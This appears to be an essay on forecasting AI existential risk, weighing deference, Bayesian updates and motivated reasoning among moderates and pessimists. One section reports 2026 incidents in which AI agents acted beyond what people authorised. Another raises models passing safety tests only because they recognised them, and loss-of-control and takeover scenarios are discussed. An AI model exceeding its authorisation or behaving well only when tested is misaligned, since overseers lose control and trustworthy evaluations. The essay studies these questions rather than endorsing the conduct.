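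Some readers objected that Garfinkel had listed only failures under a title that promised a balanced assessment. This is a serious problem, because five bad misses count more heavily against someone who made six forecasts than against someone who made 60. Others complained that the examples were old. Garfinkel replied that old forecasts are easier to judge, because people have had time to see how the technology and the arguments turned out. He also said that whether Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker is a separate question from whether his probabilities deserve extra weight. In reflections posted under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he said that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

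In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert on its panel was probably underestimating AI progress. Moderates who were reassured by the panel's slower forecasts should expect powerful AI sooner, and should probably also trust those experts a little less about the speed of AI in future. But the finding doesn't show how hard powerful AI will be to align. It doesn't show wishful thinking either, since experts who fear AI and experts who look forward to it could both have been too cautious in forecasting progress.

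### Did the 2026 incidents change anyone's mind?

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted beyond what people had authorised. These incidents are evidence about whether people can control AI, which a maths medal is not, so they bear directly on the weights.

How far such incidents should change anyone's p(doom) depends on how probable they were under each model. Suppose they had a probability of 0.4 by this stage under the benign model and 0.8 under the hard one. A moderate who gave the benign model a weight of 0.5 should then lower it to 0.33, which raises her p(doom) from 0.50 to 0.65. A pessimist who gave it 0.03 should lower it to 0.015, which raises his p(doom) from about 0.92 to 0.94. Both have updated correctly, but her estimate rises by 15 points and his by less than two. We would therefore learn more from the moderates' reactions than from the pessimists', because the pessimists'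 estimates had little room to rise.

A moderate may deny that the incidents favour either model. She could say that she expected agents to overstep their limits during the stage of partial control, and expected people to notice and companies to fix the problem. That is a good reason to keep her view if she said so before 2026, but if she thought of it afterwards, we can't tell whether she is reasoning or making an excuse. Barnett and his colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. The incidents don't contradict that statement, because an agent can exceed its authority without any such plot. A moderate who relied on the statement alone would therefore have taken no position on incidents like these.

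The alarmed statements from September 2026 don't show that anyone changed their mind. According to Axios, Hubinger said that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios doesn't give an estimate of the risk from him before the incidents, so we can't tell from its report whether they raised it. It presents his position as one that influential people in AI had held for years. The 25% figure it quotes from Amodei dates from 2025, so it can't be a reaction to the events of 2026.

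Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, said that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". This forecast is conditional and doesn't include how likely he thinks researchers are to improve alignment in time, so his p(doom) could be high or low. He also said he shares the fear of a rapid cycle in which AI improves itself. That fits his earlier promise to raise his probability of a hard takeoff if AI won a gold medal, but he gave no new number, and Axios doesn't connect his remarks with the medal or the incidents.

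The audience for such estimates clearly grew that month, as millions of people heard them for the first time. Someone who repeats an old opinion to a much larger audience can easily seem to have changed their mind.

### A checkpoint in 2028

Valentine, who suggested that some pessimists may be expressing an old private pain, proposed a way to prepare for this problem. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he asks people to seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 "feels basically like it does today". He compares this to a stop-loss order, which an investor places in advance to sell a share if its price falls too far, because he knows he may later find reasons to hold on. Valentine expects that without a checkpoint, people in 2028 will say that their timelines were a little too short but that AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) is coming very soon.

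He admits he doesn't know how to define "basically like it does today" and asks readers for suggestions. He also notes that people could explain any failed predictions in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, by saying that the scenario alarmed everyone in time. He wants them to work out beforehand what they would expect to see if this were true, and what they would expect if fear had distorted the predictions instead.

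One commenter objected that 2028 is too early. Most people he knows with fairly short timelines consider 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and most of them don't expect anything terrible to happen by 2028. He is right that survival until then would be weak evidence. Suppose the chance of catastrophe before 2028 is 10% under the hard model and practically zero under the benign model. Surviving until then favours the benign model by a factor of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, so a pessimist should raise its weight from 0.03 to about 0.033.

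An advance commitment to update needs a date, an observable event and a statement of how far the forecaster will move. Without a date, he can always ask for more time, and without an observable event, he can decide afterwards what counted. Without a stated size, he can claim to have updated by moving from 95% to 94%. Valentine gives only the date. Christiano's Olympiad post gave all three, so we can tell what he should now believe about transformative AI and takeoff, even if he hasn't said.

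Somebody could write a similar commitment about alignment. Both sides could agree on a set of tests that give the most capable models of 2028 many chances to exceed their authority, run by people outside the companies, and on how many serious violations would count as failure. Each person would then publish the probability of failure on each model. If those probabilities were 0.4 on the benign model and 0.8 on the hard one, the probabilities of passing would be 0.6 and 0.2, so a pass would favour the benign model by a factor of 3. The commitments would be:

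| | p(doom) now | If the models fail | If the models pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Pessimist | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A forecaster who says he would become more worried if the models failed must also say he would become less worried if they passed. If the models passed and the pessimist stayed at 0.92, he would have to explain what was wrong with the probabilities he had published. He might have a good answer, such as evidence that the models behaved well only because they had recognised the tests. That answer would be much better if he had listed the possibility in advance.

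Falk and Zimmermann found that people cling to an opinion once they have written it down. Publishing the planned update with the estimate may also help with this problem. A pessimist who has published only "92%" looks consistent by staying there, but if he has published the whole row of the table, he has to move to 87% after a pass to keep his word.

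## If a charge is partly true, how far should the weights move?

Suppose a pessimist publishes a plan for changing his mind, abandons it when the results come in, and later admits that he couldn't face his friends. His critics would have good evidence of motivated reasoning. If they concluded from this that his arguments for the hard model are bad, they would be committing the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by where it came from.

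### Checking the sum

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, thought people made this mistake so often that he invented a name for it, "Bulverism". In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he compares an argument to a sum. To check a sum, a person has to work through it, and guessing what whoever did it was hoping for won't help. His rule is to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why he is wrong". A comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) also quotes his complaint that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents with mere causes.

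The same thing can both cause a belief and justify it. The philosopher Roger White, in *You just believe that because* (2010), gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is named Owen. So a critic who explains how someone came to believe in the hard model hasn't yet said anything against the belief.

Readers can check parts of the AI dispute for themselves, as they could Lewis's sum. For example, pessimists argue that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence for the benign model. That argument would be no better or worse if Yudkowsky had thought of it only to protect his reputation.

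Other parts of an argument can't be checked like a sum. Anyone can check the multiplication in Violet Hour's rough estimate of extinction, but its most important number, the 7% chance that advanced AI systems would have fatal goals, was not calculated. A reader who uses that number is relying on somebody's judgement, so it matters whether a motive has distorted that judgement.

### What is a biased endorsement worth?

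Suppose an expert says that the benign model deserves substantial weight. The probability that he would say this is 0.8 if it does and, since experts make mistakes, 0.2 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of his endorsement is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Now suppose he holds shares in an AI company, and there is an even chance that they would lead him to endorse the model regardless of its merits. The probability of his endorsement becomes:

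If the model deserves weight: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

If it doesn't: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Other chances of bias give other ratios, and the last column below gives the conclusion of a reader who began undecided:

| Chance that he would endorse it regardless | Likelihood ratio | Reader's credence that the model deserves weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.80 |
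| 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The ratio never falls below 1. A shareholder's praise for the benign model may be very weak evidence for that model, but it isn't evidence for the hard one. It could count as evidence for the hard model only if he were more likely to praise the benign model when it didn't deserve weight, for instance if his company paid for reassuring statements only when its own tests had gone badly.

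If the same expert *rejects* the benign model, his shares don't weaken his testimony. He can reject it only if they haven't swayed him, so the probability that he does is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if the model deserves weight and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it doesn't. That is a ratio of 4 to 1 against the model, the same as for an expert with no shares. Warnings from employees of AI companies should likewise count in full if money is the only thing that might sway them, but for less if they also have friends who expect them to be worried. Good news from a committed pessimist should also count in full.

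Adding more experts helps less than one might hope if they share a bias. Suppose ten experts all work for the same company, and there is an even chance that its culture would make every one of them endorse the benign model. Otherwise each judges independently. If all ten endorse it, the ratio is:

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰) ≈ 1.1

Ten unanimous endorsements are weaker evidence than one, because independent experts would rarely all agree, so the company's culture is the more likely explanation. On the same assumptions, if two of the ten dissented, the other eight endorsements would be far more convincing. The same calculation applies to ten pessimists in one close circle.

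### Who may discount whom?

The even chance of bias in this example is invented. In a real dispute, somebody has to justify such a figure, and Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines how people try to. The worst way is to start by assuming one is right. A pessimist might reason that because the danger is plain and a certain moderate is clever and well informed, she must be in denial. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss any opponent, including one who knows far more.

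Inferring bias from a person's belief is more reliable when the evidence leaves no room for doubt. If a clever person has seen the photographs from space and still thinks the Earth is flat, something other than the evidence is probably responsible. This doesn't help much in the AI dispute, because both charges assume the evidence is too thin to settle the weights. An accuser can't also claim the evidence is so strong that only a biased person could reject it.

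A more promising method is to identify something that tends to bias people and show that it applies to a particular person. Ballantyne takes an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you disagrees, and then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that your own is correct, because fathers are known to favor their own children.

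But perhaps the father judges such contests professionally and has trained himself not to favour his own students. Ballantyne thinks we seldom look for such facts about people who disagree with us. A critic who mentions Carlsmith's shares, for example, should also mention the precautions he described when he joined Anthropic, though nobody knows how well they work. The accuser must also be free of the biasing factor. A pessimist who says that moderates merely copy their colleagues has to explain why he doesn't copy his own colleagues.

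The remaining method is to claim to be the unbiased party. The reasoning is that one of us is biased, and I know that I'm not. Ballantyne quotes the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who says roughly this about many of his fellow academics and admits that he may sound like "a bit of a jerk". The argument is weak because people can't tell when they are unbiased.

Ballantyne concludes that we can justifiably dismiss opponents as biased much less often than we would like, and should therefore be less confident in our controversial beliefs. A moderate and a pessimist who think each other equally well informed and can't show that the other is biased should each move some way towards the other's view. *Bias Defended* argues that an unbiased believer is generally better placed to resist this pressure than a biased one. That may be right, but it won't help a pessimist who doesn't know whether he is biased.

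### Beliefs with a suspicious history

People can also learn something worrying about where their own beliefs came from. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had gone to Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those who had gone to Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. He accepted it himself, apparently because he had gone to Oxford. Someone who became a pessimist about AI after meeting pessimists at university, and who can easily imagine having met other people instead, is in much the same position.

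One response, which Vavova (2016) attributes to White in *Irrelevant Influences*, is that disagreement is the only real worry here. Cohen should be troubled because clever people at Harvard disagree with him, and his own biography gives him no further reason to worry. Vavova answers that an influence can be worrying even if everybody agrees, as they might if a dictator had brainwashed the whole population.

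In her own example, you take part in an experiment where you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The researchers then write to tell you that hidden images in the video made half the participants read the data as favourable, and that they can't say which half you were in. It would be absurd to reply that pet therapy plainly works, so you must have seen the ordinary video, because that reply relies on the judgement the letter has put in doubt.

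Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. The mere possibility of error isn't enough. Anybody *might* have seen hidden images, but only the participants have been told there is a 50% chance that they did. Similarly, a moderate needn't lower her weight on the benign model just because people sometimes believe what comforts them. She would need some reason to think this had probably happened to her.

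Vavova doesn't give a general formula for the size of the revision, which depends on how likely the influence is and how much it would have distorted the belief. With invented numbers we can work it out. Suppose the moderate learns that there is an even chance that a wish for comfort doubled her odds on the benign model, from 1:2 to 1:1. The weight she should have given it is then either 1/3 or 1/2, with equal probability:

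0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 ≈ 0.42

With the usual illustrative risks of 0.05 and 0.95 for the two models, her p(doom) rises from 0.50 to about 0.58. If she were certain of the bias, it would rise to 0.65.

Some philosophers think that the same evidence can permit more than one rational response. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) argues that, if so, certain worries about irrelevant influences disappear. If the evidence about AI permits weights of both 0.5 and 0.03, a pessimist needn't be alarmed that different friends would have led him to a different weight. But Vavova points out that he could still have broken his own standards. He has done so if he believes in scrutinising good and bad news equally but his friends have led him to scrutinise only the good.

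Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning that something irrelevant influenced a belief doesn't justify abandoning it but does give a person a reason to investigate. For example, a pessimist who notices that all his friends agree with him might spend a month reading the best critics of his view before changing his probability estimates.

Suspicion is easier to justify for some beliefs than for others. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi is most concerned about beliefs that do the individual almost no harm if they are wrong but that other people watch closely. The p(doom) of someone who only argues about AI online fits this description well. The p(doom) of a researcher who has to decide which experiments to spend the next three years on fits it less well, although her colleagues may watch it just as closely.

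### Herd's estimate of the total

All these calculations need a figure for the size of the bias. Seth Herd attempts one in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*. He lists four stages of thinking at which bias can enter: choosing how to frame a question, selecting evidence, evaluating it and remembering it. At each stage he estimates how much the bias multiplies a person's odds on the belief she favours. He then counts each stage again for the biases of the people she trusts, and multiplies all eight numbers together:

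| | Very careful debiaser | Careful about selecting evidence | Typical thinker | Motivated, in an echo chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Selecting | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Evaluating | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Remembering | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| The four social factors combined | 1.25 | 1.69 | 3.08 | 10.08 |
| Total | 1.55 | 2.86 | 9.01 | 63.5 |
| Adjusted for correlation | 1.39 | 2.30 | 6.60 | 44.7 |
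| A warranted 50% becomes | 58% | 69% | 86% | 97% |

Herd describes the second column as a caricature of an average scientist, who reads both sides but is attached to her own framing of the question. The third column is the average participant in a psychology study. Herd aspires to the first column but doesn't claim to have reached it.

The idea behind the table is plausible. If a person reads slightly too much on one side, rates it slightly too highly and then remembers it slightly too well, the small errors can add up to a large one. But the inputs are weak, as Herd repeatedly says. He calls the framing numbers a "pure wild guess". He bases several others on experiments, mostly with students or online volunteers. He sets the very careful debiaser's biases at roughly a third of the typical ones. The social factors rest mainly on his guess that they are about as large as the individual ones.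 Without them, the typical thinker's total would be 2.9 instead of 9.01, and a warranted 50% would become 75% before any adjustment.

Herd's method of turning experimental results into odds is also a problem. People rate congenial evidence about 12% too highly, so he multiplies their odds by 1.12, but the real effect would depend on how much evidence they had. If someone has ten reports for a claim and ten against, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the reports cancel out. But if she overrates the strength of the ten she likes by 12%, as measured by the logarithm of the ratio, her odds go up by a factor of 2.3. With only one report on each side, they go up by a factor of less than 1.1. The typical thinker's factor of 1.9 for selecting evidence has the same weakness, because reading nearly twice as many articles on one side doesn't make the odds nearly twice as high. If the extra articles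 repeat one argument, they should hardly change her odds.

The eight biases may also fail to push in the same direction. Herd guesses a correlation of 0.7 between them, which he considers low. He says that he multiplies the total by this number, but the figures in his table come from multiplying only the part above 1:

1 + 0.7 × (9.01 − 1) ≈ 6.6

Neither method follows from the definition of a correlation. A more standard calculation treats each bias as an addition to the logarithm of the odds and estimates the typical size of their sum. It gives about 1.5, 2.5, 6.8 and 37 for the four columns, so Herd's shortcut introduces little error. The guessed correlation matters more. If it were 0.2, the typical thinker's factor would be 3.8, and a warranted 50% would become 79%.

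No correlation can fix double counting. If a pessimist reads an article because a friend recommended it, only one piece of evidence has been selected, but the table can count it twice, once as his selection and once as his friend's. On the other hand, Herd leaves out a habit he suspects is important, that of treating other people's conclusions as fresh evidence. If Anna raises her p(doom) because Ben's is high, and Carla then raises hers because both of theirs are, Carla has counted Ben's opinion twice.

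### Correcting the moderate and the pessimist

With these reservations, Herd's factors can suggest how bias might affect the two people in the opening example. The moderate gives the benign model a weight of 0.5, or odds of 1:1, and the pessimist gives it 0.03, or odds of about 1:32, so their odds differ by a factor of about 32.

Suppose both charges are true. The moderate has inflated her odds on the benign model, the pessimist has inflated his on the hard one, and each did so by the 2.3 that Herd assigns to someone careful about selecting evidence. To undo this, we divide her odds by 2.3 and multiply his by 2.3. Her weight on the benign model falls to 0.30 and his rises to 0.07. The table gives their corrected p(doom) for this factor and for some others:

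| Bias removed from each | Moderate's p(doom) | Pessimist's p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1.39 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 2.3 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 5.7 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 6.6 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 44.7 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

At 2.3 the gap shrinks from 42 percentage points to 21. The moderate moves much further than the pessimist, although both had the same bias, because a given change in odds moves a probability more near the middle of the scale than near the end. Their odds still differ by a factor of about six, which they would have to explain by something else, such as different starting assumptions.

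Opposed biases of about 5.7 each would explain the whole disagreement, and Herd's factor for a typical thinker, 6.6, is more than enough. So the moderate and the pessimist might agree if neither were biased. But the table doesn't show that this is likely, since large enough biases could explain almost any disagreement. With the echo-chamber factor, the moderate should have been the more pessimistic of the two.

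A compromise at 0.82 is fair only if their biases are equal and opposite, and nothing in the example makes them so. If the moderate's wish for comfort accounts for the whole factor of 32 and the pessimist has no bias, the right answer is 0.92. If the pessimist's bias accounts for all of it and the moderate has none, the right answer is 0.50. They might also share the same bias. If a wish for comfort inflated both people's odds on the benign model by a factor of 2.3, removing it would raise the moderate's p(doom) to 0.68 and the pessimist's to 0.94, and their odds would still differ by the same factor as before.

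Confirmation bias is harder to apply to the moderate than to the pessimist. Herd's factors inflate whichever belief a person favours, and someone at exactly 50% favours neither model. She might be attached to seeming balanced and dismiss strong evidence in both directions. Dividing her odds by 2.3 would then be the wrong correction, because this bias would have kept her in the middle.

A blanket correction would also harm people who don't need it. One reader of Herd's post had scored as quite underconfident on a short calibration quiz. Another had learned from a few months of forecasting that he should be slightly more confident, and recalled reading that about 20% of people are like him. Herd suspects that such people are rare. A different reader objected that someone can understand all sides of an expert disagreement and justifiably remain confident. Herd agreed, but said that people think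 they are in this position far more often than they are.

### Applying the charge to oneself

A person has to accept that she has a bias before she can correct it. Ballantyne describes the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in others much more readily than in oneself, which Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross tested directly in 2002. Later work suggests that this happens partly because people judge others by their behavior but judge themselves by looking inward, and most biases can't be felt. Someone who remembers trying hard to be fair will naturally think she was.

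Telling people what others are thinking doesn't correct this. In experiments Ballantyne reports, observers read or heard detailed accounts of other people's thoughts, believed the accounts, and still thought those people were more biased than themselves. Disagreement makes it worse. Students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq saw him as more biased by self-interest than supporters did. A moderate may likewise notice a pessimist's salary but overlook the same salary when another moderate earns it.

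Ballantyne compares bias to hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs a pilot's reasoning at high altitude without her noticing. She can't rule it out by rechecking her fuel calculation, because a faulty calculation would look fine to her, so she needs an oxygen detector. In an old experiment with a low-pressure chamber, two scientists turned blue and could hardly stand, yet after onlookers let the air back in, an angry note about whoever had turned the tap appeared in the record. Similarly, someone arguing about AI learns very little about whether she is biased by rereading her own arguments and finding them convincing.

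Learning about bias doesn't necessarily help either. Yudkowsky warned that people who know the names of many biases can use them against any argument they dislike, and so become harder to persuade. A study of political beliefs that Herd cites offers some support for this. The people with the strongest opinions and most knowledge spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to attack them. But Herd also says the claim that expertise increases bias has failed to replicate, though expertise doesn't usually reduce bias either.

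The best-known remedy is to "consider the opposite", which means arguing against one's own first judgement. Ballantyne notes that psychologists recommend it but warn that it can backfire, because the harder people try, the more they may convince themselves that they were right. One possible reason is that good objections get harder to find after the first few, and people take the difficulty as a sign that there are none. If so, a pessimist should look for the two or three best reasons to raise his weight on the benign model rather than try to find 20.

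Having an opponent check the result may work better. One of Herd's readers recalls arguing with a religious apologist for months before they agreed to swap sides for a week. Two weeks later, the apologist announced that he had become an agnostic atheist. This is a single story, told by the person whose side won, but it fits Little and Nunnari's finding that people's views move towards whatever position they have to argue for. If a moderate and a pessimist swapped sides, each would be drawn towards the other's view.

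Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, whose account of debiasing Ballantyne uses, are "rather pessimistic" that people, even psychologists who know the research, can correct their own biases. A person has to notice the bias, know its direction and size, want to remove it and be able to. Universities and journals often avoid the problem through recusal, in which someone with a conflict of interest leaves the decision to others. People can't leave their own p(doom) to others, but a company employee can let an outsider decide whether her employer passed a safety test, and a well-known pessimist can let someone else judge a study that criticises his work.

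Herd suggests some smaller habits, which he calls speculative. One is to notice when one stops thinking, since a person who stops as soon as she likes the answer can reason correctly at every step and still end up biased. Another is to give two estimates, one based only on one's own reasoning and one that also considers other people's opinions, so that listeners don't count the same opinion twice. He also recommends being nice to opponents, because people who feel attacked want to fight back, and he thinks they keep arguing in their heads after the conversation ends. If he is right, accusing someone of motivated reasoning will tend to make their reasoning more motivated, even when the accusation is true.
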